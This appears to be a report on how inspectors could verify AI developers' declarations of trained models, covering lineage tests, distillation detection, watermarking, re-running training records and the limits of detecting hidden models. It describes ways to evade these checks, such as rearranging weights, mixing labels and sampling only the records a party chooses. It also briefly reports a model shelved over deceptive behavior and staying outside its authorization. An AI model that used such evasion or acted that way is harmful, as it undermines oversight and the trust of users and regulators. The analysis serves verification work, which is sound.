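Here d is the number of rows in M, tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has rows (3, 1) and (0, 1), then tr(M) is 4 and d is 2. The first part is 2 × I, and the remainder E has rows (1, 1) and (0, −1).

Training generally gives residual networks a large first part, which can make unrelated models look similar. The remainder is specific to one training run, and fine-tuning usually changes it little. The method therefore discards the first part, a step called centring, and measures how closely the remainders of matching blocks in the two models point in the same direction. This measure, averaged over all blocks, is close to 1 for most related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

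Among language models of about 30 million parameters, descendants scored at least 0.855 and unrelated models at most 0.004. Thakur and Khoury also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 7B with ten public models of the same shape. Two fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99. A third descendant, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models all scored below 0.001. Student models distilled from a teacher into fresh weights score like unrelated models, so detecting distillation requires other methods.

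On undisguised models, a plain comparison of the two sets of weights did as well as the new method. The new method does better when someone has rearranged a model's weights to hide their origin without changing what the model does. Some of these rearrangements cancel out in the multiplication, so the score stays the same. Rearrangement removed more than 93% of the plain comparison's signal on four public models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An attack aimed at the signature itself can still defeat the new method. In a small network, such an attack lowered the score to the level of an unrelated model with a 1.5% loss of performance, although doing so reliably required a 12% loss.

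The two models must have the same number of blocks and the same width, so the method cannot compare models with different architectures. The score is the same in both directions and does not show which model came first. The method also needs independently trained models of the same shape to show how high unrelated models can score. With seven of them, it can formally guarantee only a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 8, however far the tested pair scores above them. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take 99 models. A frontier developer may use dimensions that nobody else has used, and then there would be no independent models to compare.

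All these lineage tests also need a suspected ancestor. They can refute a developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch, but a negative result excludes only the ancestors that the inspector tested.

| Method | Access the inspector needs | Models tested | Accuracy | Tested against a party that wants to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from rounding damage (*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*) | Weights | 160 million to 12 billion parameters | Not validated for estimating D at frontier scale | No |
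| Size from memorised text (Nikolić) | Prompts and answers | 8 to 405 billion | Within a factor of two for dense models | No |
| Data proportions (Huang and colleagues) | Base and final weights, samples from each domain | Just over 100 million | Average error of 4.6 to 10.4 percentage points | No |
| Substitute data (Morris and colleagues) | Base and final weights, training settings, a large text collection | 355 million to 3 billion | 80% on news stories, against 88% with the true data | No |
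| Lineage from outputs (Nikolić and colleagues) | Prompts and answers for both models and the controls | 30 million to 4 billion | Finds 80–90% of relationships | No |
| Lineage from data order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Model's predictions, ancestor's ordered training data | 1 to 12 billion | Very strong evidence in all but six of over 40 cases | Main results cover fine-tuning, not deliberate disguise |
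| Lineage from centred remainders (Thakur and Khoury) | Both sets of weights, unrelated models of the same shape | Small networks, 30 million, and public models of about 7 billion | No errors on the test pairs | Yes, against some disguises |

### What training records add

If a developer keeps records while it trains, an inspector can check much more, including D. The records would list the data used at each step and include regular checkpoints. The inspector can repeat short stretches of the training and see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that partial re-running can verify practically every property of a run, including the architecture, the data and the settings. The developer would give its records to a data centre that both sides trust, which would re-run parts of the training.

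*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the integrity of training, shows how this can work:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the starting state, a list of the data used and the final weights.
2. The developer publishes a short code calculated from all these files. If it changed any file later, the file would no longer match the code.
3. A random draw, which nobody could have predicted before the code was published, selects the segments to check.
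4. The checker restores the starting state of each selected segment, repeats the training steps and measures how far the result is from the recorded final weights.

The last step needs some tolerance because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *SciCheck* includes re-running because statistical tests on the submitted records cannot by themselves show that anyone carried out the training.

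Re-running a small sample of segments can be enough to catch a developer who invented some of them. If a fraction f of the segments are invented, and re-running always exposes an invented one, the chance of catching the developer with k checks is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 10% of the segments are invented, 22 checks give a 90% chance. If the run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP had 10,000 segments, those checks would repeat 0.22% of the work, which would take a hundred chips about four days at the speed assumed earlier. If only 1% of the segments were invented, the inspector would need 230 checks for the same chance, and the work would take about six weeks.

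The length of the segments also affects storage and checking time. *OVIG* (2026), another re-running system, lets the operator choose the number of steps between saved states. A run of 100,000 steps saved every 100 steps has 1,000 segments. Saving every 1,000 steps cuts this to 100 segments and needs about a tenth of the storage, but each check takes ten times as long.

The inspector also has to know that the records belong to the declared model, since a developer could submit a genuine record of one run with the weights from another. *Training Witnesses* recalculates identifying codes from the final weights and looks for them in the training record, and the check fails if they are missing. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues could provide further evidence, because the inspector would now have the training data in order and could see whether the declared model's memorization of the data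 reflects that order.

Together, these checks can establish D. If the developer left out part of the run, one segment's final weights would not match the next segment's starting weights. The developer could invent a segment to connect them, but a random check might select that segment. The inspector also has to confirm that the first recorded weights were random, since otherwise the record may leave out earlier training. Re-running can also expose overstated compute, which a developer might use to explain what its chips were doing during a hidden run.

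The main drawback is that the trusted data centre would need the developer's training data, code and intermediate weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors might also want evidence that does not depend on the developer's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested in 2025 that individual chips could occasionally save a signed copy of the part of the model in their memory, and estimated that this would take one to five years to develop.

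## Can a declared model reveal an undeclared one?

Sometimes it can, because a hidden model that helped to make a declared one may have left traces that an inspector can detect. But most of the available tests compare the declared model with a suspected source, so the inspector must already know that the source exists.

An undeclared model can contribute to a declared one in three ways. It can be a teacher, which writes answers that the developer trains the declared model on. It can be an ancestor, which provides the weights that the developer starts from. It can also be a tool for preparing the training data, for example by rewriting web pages or scoring them so that the developer can discard the worst.

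Among undeclared models, an ancestor usually leaves the clearest trace in a declared model. Lineage tests need a suspected ancestor, but an inspector might infer a missing one from its descendants. Suppose a company declares that it trained two models separately from scratch, but a lineage test shows that they are related. Either one descends from the other, or both descend from a third model. If the training records rule out the first possibility and no public model matches, the company probably has an undeclared ancestor. The inspector can't make this inference if the company declares only one descendant.

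Examining a declared model may not reveal an undeclared one that was used to build it. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) trace how developers use existing models to build new ones, and argue that filtering, rewriting and similar uses leave little or no trace in the new model's parameters. For example, a model used to select pages written by people adds no text of its own to the training data.

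A teacher's influence is easier to detect, since the student learns directly from its words. Most research on the problem therefore concerns distillation.

### How tests identify a teacher

The overall similarity between a student model's writing and a possible teacher's is poor evidence that one was trained on the other. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger models, and overall similarity identified the teacher barely better than chance. Grammatical patterns were more informative. A teacher may often use a certain sequence of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, preposition, article, and its students learn to do the same. A classifier that used the most common four-word patterns identified the right teacher roughly 50–70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

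Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assume that the tester has the student's weights and can query each suspected teacher, but has no training data. An inspector with a declared model and a list of suspects would be in the same position. For models that classify images, the method has three steps:

1. It trains a generator, a network that produces artificial images, to make images that the student classifies with confidence. The student's weights guide this training.
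2. It shows the images to the student and to every suspected teacher.
3. It measures how much their answers differ and names the suspect whose answers are closest to the student's.

With 100 artificial images, Shi and colleagues' method chose the right teacher out of four in 87–89% of cases on a standard set of small pictures, and out of three in 75–79% of cases on a harder set. On ten public image generators with three possible teachers, it made no mistakes once it had 50 images to compare. A yes-or-no version, tried on 30 pairs of models of which 10 were true teacher–student pairs, was 86% accurate with 50 images and 80% accurate with 100. Always answering "no" would have been 67% accurate.

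The method can fail when the teacher's influence is weak. A developer can train a student partly on the teacher's answers and partly on ordinary correct labels. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, which did not include language models, the student's outputs were sometimes no closer to its teacher's than to an unrelated model's when the teacher's answers carried less than half of the weight. A developer could deliberately choose such a mixture to hide the teacher.

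### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do test language models. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so a student may predict the wrong teacher's text best. Their method instead asks which teacher's text the student has become better at predicting since an earlier version of itself, called the reference. For each answer y by a suspected teacher, the score is:

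score = L_ref(y) − L_student(y)

Here L is a model's loss on y, averaged over its tokens. Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers is 1.20 for the reference and 0.90 for the student, while the loss on teacher B's answers is 0.80 for the reference and 0.70 for the student. The student predicts B's answers better, but the method identifies A as the teacher because the student's loss is 0.30 lower than the reference's on A's answers and only 0.10 lower on B's.

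Rawat and colleagues trained students from four small models, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, using two sets of mathematical questions. They kept the 19 students that improved and added a decoy to the three candidate teachers. The method identified the right teacher for all 19, even though the test questions differed from the training questions. Without the reference, the student's loss alone pointed to the wrong teacher for every student of two of the three teachers. In a further test, 32 training examples were enough for the method to identify each teacher.

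The method also worked on seven public models that their makers had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among ten candidates every time.

These results depend on conditions that an inspector may not be able to meet. The tester needs the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven public models fell from 100% to zero. Unusual instructions to the teacher also disguised its style. When one teacher had to follow a special format unknown to the tester, the method identified it for only two of four students. This rose to three of four after the tester showed the suspects examples of the student's writing.

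Accuracy also depends on which earlier version serves as the reference. For one of the three teachers, accuracy was perfect with a version that could already follow instructions and zero with one that could not. Outsiders often lack a suitable earlier version, but an agreement could require the developer to provide one.

An inspector could use this method on a developer that declares both a teacher and its student but denies the link between them. Both models would be available to test, and a positive result would show that the declaration was incorrect, but it would not reveal an undeclared model.

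### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied their method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer.

Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B in November 2024 and the finished model in March 2025. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. With the preview as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 scored well above every other suspect on both sets of questions, so Alibaba may have trained the finished model on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This is the strongest of the three cases because the reference is close to the model under test and DeepSeek-R1 came out after the preview but before the finished model.

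The QwQ preview and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 both ranked near the top among the suspected teachers of DeepSeek-R1. Rawat and colleagues added a second test, based on o1's tendency to write unusual characters where most models use plain ones. They prepared two versions of each o1 answer, one with the original characters and one with plain codes in their place. A model trained on o1's answers should find the original version easier to predict, relative to its reference. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four models they had trained on o1's answers, at most 0.037 for models that probably had not learned from o1, and 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1.

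The size of that figure is hard to interpret because the reference was an older and much smaller DeepSeek model, and a poor reference can enlarge the difference. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the difference was 0.32 when the reference was a smaller model from the same release and 0.83 when it was the much older GPT-2 XL. One of the paper's six authors also works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models. Rawat and colleagues call these case studies preliminary.

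GPT-OSS had no good reference model. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. OpenAI may have used them, or all of these models may have learned from o1, directly or indirectly. Each model may have learned from several of the others, so a high-scoring model may be the teacher, the teacher's own teacher, or another student of the same teacher.

Every suspected model in these cases was already known. DeepSeek-R1 could top the list for QwQ-32B only because DeepSeek had released it.

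### When the teacher is not on the list

Wadhwa and colleagues state that their method assumes the true teacher is among the candidates. A method that always picks the closest candidate will identify the wrong model if the true teacher is missing. An inspector looking for an undeclared teacher would always face this problem.

Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list of suspects and checked whether the method named another model instead. For this test, they used a version of the method that names the top suspect only if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a threshold on both sets of questions.

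| Students tested | Models used to set the threshold | Right teacher named when listed | Wrong teacher named when the right one was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 trained for the study | Included other students of the same teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The same 19 | Included no students of that teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| 7 public students of DeepSeek-R1 | Included the other six | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

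The second row is the most relevant to an undeclared model, because an inspector would have no known students of a secret teacher from which to set the threshold. Under those conditions, the method flagged the wrong model in about a quarter of cases. The zeros are also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a method with a true rate of 15% would make no errors in 19 trials about one time in twenty.

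When the teacher is undeclared, a method that works properly identifies no teacher. But the result is the same when there was no teacher, or when the teacher's influence was too faint to detect. The inspector learns that the declared models don't explain the model under inspection, but not whether an undeclared one does.

Other recent methods have the same limit. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes an attribution method that can reject every candidate and that worked in controlled tests. The teacher's grammatical patterns survived later reinforcement learning, which developers often add after distillation. But the method depends on the candidate list, and the paper leaves open how an outside auditor should draw one up. Adding close relatives of the teacher to the list also made the method much worse at naming the exact model. A secret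 teacher may well be a larger relative of models that the company has declared, so the test could attribute the teacher's influence to a declared model.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) attributes texts to families of models. After training on text from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, its method correctly traced two students of GPT built on different base models. Four deployed models with no reported teacher also mostly resembled a single family, about as strongly as the students with known teachers. However, the method assigns each text to whichever of the three families fits best, so it would also assign a model with an unknown teacher to one of them.

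An inspector could find evidence of an undeclared model by elimination. Suppose a company hands over training data containing a million worked solutions that a model evidently wrote. The inspector asks which model wrote them and with what instructions. If the company names a model, the inspector can give it the same questions and instructions and compare the results. If the named model writes quite differently, and no other declared or public model fits, there is a serious possibility that an undeclared model wrote the solutions.

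Similar reasoning applied to North Korea's samples, which pointed to plutonium that inspectors had never seen. The inference is weaker here because plutonium decays at a fixed rate, while a developer can change a model's style with a sentence of instructions. A mismatch might only mean that the developer has lost the instructions or used a second model to rewrite the solutions. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would identify the original model or the one that rewrote its solutions.

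A leak could also supply a suspected teacher to test. The reference-based score needs the weights, or at least the predicted probabilities, of the student and its earlier version, but only text from the teacher. Rawat and colleagues used about 200 answers per teacher in their detection tests. An employee who copied a few hundred of a secret model's answers, including the reasoning, might therefore give the inspector enough to test whether a declared model had learned from it, without leaking any weights. But the leak itself would have revealed the secret model, and the test would only confirm that the company had used it.

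### Marks planted in a teacher's outputs

Developers can make distillation of their models easier to detect by watermarking all of the models' output. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary is marked "green" at each step, and the model produces green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student model trained on this text also produces them slightly more often. The developer can then use the key to measure how often a suspected student produces green tokens.

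Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, improve on this scheme by favouring green tokens that a student is especially likely to learn from. They also give a formula for how surprising a count would be if the student had never seen the marked text:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of places where the owner checks the student's choice, g is the share of those choices that are green, and γ is the share expected by chance. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a student chooses a green token in 52% of 10,000 places. Then p = exp(−8), or about 0.0003, so an unrelated model would produce such a result at most about once in 3,000 tests.

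*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such marks survive distillation. It tested students that had learned mathematical reasoning from a marked teacher, using only the students' outputs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its method detected 79% of the students with marks that were easiest to detect and 45% of those with the hardest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier method. The mark also survived compression and reinforcement learning, though further training on unmarked text made it harder to detect from outputs alone.

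These methods are meant to help an owner catch somebody else. Using them requires the secret key, and Chang and colleagues' method also requires fresh text from the marked teacher. A company that is hiding its own teacher has no reason to plant a mark or to give the inspector the key. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic marks the text of Claude models released since August 2026. A company with such a policy might mark a secret model out of habit, but it could easily turn the marking off. Planted marks can therefore help establish that a declared model learned from a rival's product, but not that it learned from a model its own developer concealed.

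### Models missing from the paperwork

Documents can reveal a missing model without any test on weights. Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a system that uses an AI agent to reconstruct which models and datasets went into a new model. It works as follows:

1. The agent collects a model's official papers, documentation and code.
2. It identifies every model and dataset they mention, and works out when different names refer to the same thing.
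3. It records how each one contributed, with a passage from the source as evidence.
4. It repeats the process for each of those models and datasets, and so on back.

On four releases with unusually full documentation (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3), ModSleuth found 1,060 links that an automated check then verified, compared with 314 for the best general-purpose AI system given the same task. Some chains were eight steps long. Including links found while investigating the other releases, the total was 1,654. Only 28 of these were cases in which one model started from another's weights, while 350 involved models that generated, filtered or otherwise processed data. Even a perfect lineage test would therefore miss most of the models that contributed.

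Several of the discrepancies are the kind an inspector would look for. According to the main paper on DR Tulu, OpenAI's models generated the model's training data. The paper's appendix mentions data from another system, whose code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so Anthropic's model probably contributed too. SmolLM3's documentation doesn't name Meta's Llama as a source, but its developers trained it on web pages selected by a classifier that had learned from Llama's ratings. Some of the links surprised the models' developers, so a missing entry isn't necessarily a sign of concealment.

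All of these overlooked sources were known models. ModSleuth can find only what somebody wrote down, so its results are a lower bound on the true number of links. It has almost nothing to search when a company publishes no code or data. An AI model also did much of the verification, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent that found the links.

The approach would be more powerful in an inspection with access to a company's internal files. A training script has to specify which model to load, and it may use an internal name. If a script loads a model that matches no entry in the declaration, the inspector has a specific lead. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that working out which names refer to the same model was one of the hardest parts of the task, so many of these leads would turn out to be other names for declared models. A company could also edit its files to hide a model, but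 it would have to make consistent changes across scripts, datasets and logs.

### More capability than the compute explains

A model may also arouse suspicion by performing better than its declared compute would suggest. An inspector could plot the declared compute of many models against their test scores and look for outliers. Suppose a company declares a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the resulting model performs like others that took 10²⁵. One explanation is that the model learned from an undeclared teacher trained with far more compute.

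The company may also have understated the compute used for the declared model. The declaration would then be incorrect but not necessarily incomplete, and the test scores would look the same as if the company had left out a model.

Several innocent explanations are also possible. The company may have found a better algorithm or chosen its data more carefully. Because methods improve over time, newer models will look suspicious against any curve based on older ones. The company may also have trained on public text written by other models, knowingly or not.

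Rawat and colleagues' experiments show that a model can improve substantially with very little compute. One student model with 3 billion parameters solved 39.8% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. After training on about 1,000 answers from the openly available GPT-OSS-120B, it solved 53.4%. By the usual formula, that training took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold. An inspector who looked only at the student's compute would have trouble explaining the improvement, even though nobody had hidden anything.

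The scores may also be misleading. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that developers often use the same benchmarks for training and testing. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, served as training data in 43 of the links they recorded and as a test in 25. Most such cases did not involve leaked test questions, but training on similar questions can still raise a model's score without making it more capable in general.

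Standing out in this way is weak evidence of a hidden teacher because it has so many innocent causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of companies have a hidden teacher, and that 60% of their declared models stand out, compared with 20% of other companies' models. A model that stands out would then have about a 14% chance of having a hidden teacher, which might justify a closer look but not an accusation.

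An inspector could narrow the possibilities by asking the company to demonstrate its explanation. If the company credits a new algorithm, it can train two small models on the same data, one with the new algorithm and the other with a standard algorithm. If it credits its data, it can train one small model on that data and another on ordinary web text. If the data accounts for the difference, the inspector can ask who or what wrote it. These demonstrations take little compute compared with the original run, but some improvements appear only in large models, so a failed demonstration wouldn't prove that the company had lied.

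### What an alarm establishes

An inspector may test every declared and public model and still find evidence suggesting that an unlisted teacher contributed to a declared one. The inspector then has good reason to ask questions but knows very little about the hidden model.

The strength of the trace does not indicate the teacher's size. In Rawat and colleagues' detection tests, the method detected all six students of a teacher with 8 billion parameters, but only one of seven students of a teacher with 70 billion. The smaller teacher wrote out its reasoning and the larger one did not, which probably mattered more than size. An agreement with a compute threshold would cover only some teachers, and the inspector could not tell from the trace whether this teacher was one of them.

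The teacher's training date is only slightly easier to determine. If the trace appears in one version of the declared model and not in the previous one, the teacher's text entered the training data between the two, but the teacher itself could be years older. The trace doesn't identify the teacher's owner either. The company might have trained the teacher itself, bought access to another company's unreleased model, or acquired a dataset without knowing how its seller had made it. In the last two cases, the company may have had no duty to declare the teacher.

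The inspector can ask the company for records of how it produced its training data, the name of any model that wrote part of that data, and the instructions it gave that model. If the company names a public model as the teacher, the inspector can test that model using the methods that compare known candidates. If the company invents an explanation, the inspector can therefore check that statement for correctness too.

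## What can no test on declared weights show?

A test on declared weights can detect a hidden model only if that model left some trace in a declared one. Without a trace, even a perfect test gives an inspector no alarm to follow up.

### Why a better test would not help

The argument has three premises:

1. The hidden model had no influence on the declared models.
2. Nothing else links them. Whatever made the party more likely to train a hidden model did not also change the declared ones.
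3. The inspector examines the declared weights and nothing else.

Let H mean that a hidden model exists, and let W stand for the declared weights. If premises 1 and 2 hold, any particular set of weights is as likely with a hidden model as without one:

P(W | H) = P(W | no H)

A test raises an alarm for some sets of weights and not for others. The chance of an alarm is the total probability of all the sets that raise one, and this total is the same whether a party has nothing to hide or has an isolated hidden model. The test's detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate. A test that flags 5% of parties with nothing to hide also flags 5% of parties with an isolated hidden model.

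Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the consequence:

odds of a hidden model after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

When the two rates are equal, the odds stay where they were. The same is true after a clean result.

The proof doesn't depend on how the test works, so it also covers tests that nobody has invented yet. No test on the declared weights can detect an isolated hidden model, because such a model has no effect on those weights. Researchers may still find a reliable way to estimate training compute, since longer training does change a model's weights.

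Several ways of discovering a hidden model seem to contradict this argument, but each of them breaks one of the premises.

| How the inspector might learn of a hidden model | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| A declared model learned from a hidden teacher | No influence |
| Two declared models share an ancestor that the party did not declare | No influence |
| The hidden run used up chips, so the party trained its declared models for less time | No influence |
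| Only rich companies can afford secret models, and their declared models are also larger | No other link |
| A training script loads a model that is not in the declaration | Weights only |
| An employee reports the model | Weights only |
| The declared work does not account for all the chips' time | Weights only |

North Korea's undeclared plutonium broke the first premise, because it had apparently passed through the same glove boxes as the declared plutonium.

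Two of the exceptions in the table are of little use to an inspector who has only weights. If a hidden run took chips away from a declared model, the declared model would be trained less than it could have been. To detect this, the inspector would have to know how long the company could have trained it, which depends on how many chips the company has. The link through wealth is even weaker, because it would make the inspector only slightly more suspicious of every rich company, including the honest ones, and the inspector could learn which companies are rich from their accounts.

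### What a clean result is worth

In practice, an inspector won't know whether a hidden model would have left a trace. Suppose 20% of companies have a hidden model, and a quarter of hidden models leave a trace in a declared one. The inspector's test catches 80% of traces and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no trace. All these figures are invented.

Out of 2,000 companies, 400 have a hidden model. In 100 of these cases the model left a trace, and the test detects 80 of them. In the other 300 the model left no trace, but the test flags 15 of them by chance. The test also falsely flags 80 of the 1,600 companies that have no hidden model.

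That makes 175 alarms, 95 of them for companies with a hidden model, so an alarm raises the chance that a company has one from 20% to about 54%. The other 1,825 companies get a clean result, but 305 of them have a hidden model, so a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17%.

The outcome depends heavily on how many hidden models leave a trace:

| Share of hidden models that leave a trace | Chance of a hidden model after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
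|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A quarter | 17% | 54% |
| Half | 13% | 68% |
| All | 5% | 80% |

Improving the test makes clean results only somewhat more reliable. If the test caught every trace and never gave a false alarm, an alarm would prove that a company had a hidden model. But a company with a clean result would still have about a 16% chance of having one, because the 300 companies whose hidden models left no trace would also pass. Running several tests on the same weights has the same limit, and each extra test adds false alarms.

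Distillation researchers can measure how often a test detects a trace of a teacher model, because they train the student models themselves and know which teacher each one had. They can't measure what share of hidden models leave a trace, because that would require counting hidden models that nobody has found. Companies can also affect this share. A company that knows about the test can avoid using its hidden model to train its products, so the share is probably lower among companies that are trying to hide something than it is overall.

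### Samples that the party chooses

An inspector who has examined most of a company's models may still know little about the rest, depending on who chose which models to examine.

Suppose a company has 40 models and 4 of them break a rule. An inspector with a full list picks 10 at random and tests them without error. The chance of finding at least one of the 4 is about 70%, and it rises to about 95% if the inspector tests 20. If the inspector finds nothing among the 20, they can reasonably conclude that few or none of the 40 break the rule.

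Now suppose the company declares 36 models and leaves out the 4. The inspector tests all 36 and finds nothing wrong. The tests cover 90% of the company's models, but they are worse evidence about all 40 than the random sample of 10, because the company left out the models that would have failed.

Choosing at random from the 36 would not help, because the conclusion would apply only to those 36. Similarly, nuclear inspectors sample items from a state's inventory, and their detection probabilities apply only to that inventory. To learn anything about completeness from a sample, the inspector needs to draw it from a list that the party could not edit.

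A party can also manipulate a sample that looks random. Baker and colleagues describe this problem with records of how customers use a model, which may be too sensitive to keep in full. A company could calculate a short code from each record and keep only the records whose codes fall within a set range. But it could fill the sample with harmless cases by making tiny changes to records until their codes fell where it wanted. Baker and colleagues think it more feasible for the inspector to pick from the codes without seeing the data. Even then, the inspector can't pick a code that the company never submitted.

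### Weights do not have to add up

Inspectors in North Korea could avoid this problem because quantities of plutonium have to balance, so a shortfall in one place points to a surplus in another.

If a developer declares three models, an inspector can't add up their parameters to work out whether a fourth is missing, because there is no fixed total to compare the sum with. Copying a model doesn't use up the original, and deleting one doesn't change the remaining files.

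Weights are also easy to hide. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes a building full of chips, but the trained model takes up about two terabytes and fits on a drive that someone could carry out in a pocket. Baker and colleagues, in a calculation about storage costs, cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive.

A company could also delete a teacher once the student had learned from it. If the rule covers every model the company has trained, a declaration that omits the teacher is still incomplete, but an inspector could search every disk the company owns and not find the teacher. A nuclear state that wanted to get rid of 8 kg of plutonium would still have to put it somewhere, and an inspector could find it there.

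### Where a violator would go instead

Baker and colleagues assume that a violator takes the route on which it is least likely to be caught. If so, better tests on declared models may only lead it to choose a different route.

Suppose a company that wants a prohibited model has three options. It could declare the model and lie about its size, with a 60% chance of being caught. It could train the model in secret and distil it into a product, with a 30% chance. Or it could train the model in secret and keep it apart from everything it declares, with a 5% chance. Better tests on declared models then raise the first figure to 95% and the second to 80%, but leave the third at 5%. A company that cared only about avoiding detection would already have chosen the third option, so the better tests would make no difference.

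Baker and colleagues say this reasoning holds only if no route has drawbacks so large that the violator would accept a greater risk to avoid them. Keeping a model isolated does have drawbacks, because the company can't sell it or use its answers to train something it does sell. Some companies would have preferred distillation for that reason, and better tests might persuade them that the secret model is no longer worth training. Such tests would have some value even if they never caught anyone, because they would reduce the profit from cheating.

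How much they would reduce it depends on what the company wants the model for. A model that is never used in a product can still search for weaknesses in other people's software, plan research or write code. It could also write the program that trains the next declared model. Strictly speaking, that would influence the declared model, but the influence would be very hard to find in the weights, because a training program does the same thing whoever wrote it.

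This difficulty would affect a rule now under discussion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have had access to the model for at least 90 days before such use. If a company broke either version of the rule by letting a new model write its successor's training code, the successor's weights would be unlikely to reveal it, so an inspector would need the company's logs.

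### How much outsiders never see

Recent events give some idea of how much AI development happens outside released models. No company is known to have breached a duty to declare any of the models described here, and a company can have good reasons, including safety, for keeping a model unreleased.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 but held it back. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI said it had wanted the model to be better at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

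A shelved model can still be a starting point for later training. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 from GPT-6.1's weights, an inspector with both sets of weights could probably confirm it with a lineage test. If OpenAI went back to an earlier model instead, GPT-6.2 might contain no trace of GPT-6.1. We know GPT-6.1 existed because OpenAI announced its decision to shelve the model. The jump from 6 to 6.2 would also have made people wonder, but a company that wanted to hide a model would not reserve a version number for it.

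Outsiders know about another OpenAI model only through the mathematics it has produced. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that the internal model produced from about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI is working on releasing the model but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

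An inspector probably could not use the reference-based test for distillation on these manuscripts to check whether another model had learned from this one. The test failed on public models when it had only final answers. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results, and those summaries are abridged.

There may be many more such models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources for Axios. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises the Axios article as saying that both companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson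 told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The claims about capability come from insiders, and outsiders can't test them because they don't have access to the models.

Companies use unreleased models internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list uses that include AI research, writing training data and testing other models. They quote Anthropic as saying that staff "widely used" its Mythos model in the later stages of the model's development. They want companies to disclose how each internal model is related to the public ones, for example whether a public model is a distilled version of it. An inspector with that information would have a suspected teacher or ancestor to test, which most forensic methods require. The information would still come from the company, so it would be another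 declaration to check.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why outside evidence is so scarce. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers study it and competitors take it apart. None of this happens when a model stays inside the company, so regulators can't reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist. Kwon and Casper point out that the problem is circular, because regulators need information to oversee these systems but can only compel companies to provide it through oversight. They add that companies can keep adjusting an internal model without ever producing a fixed version, so even an honest company might find it hard to say how many models it has. Researchers have much the same problem as regulators. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing companies' internal use of AI, acknowledges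 a "significant information gap" about how companies organise that use.

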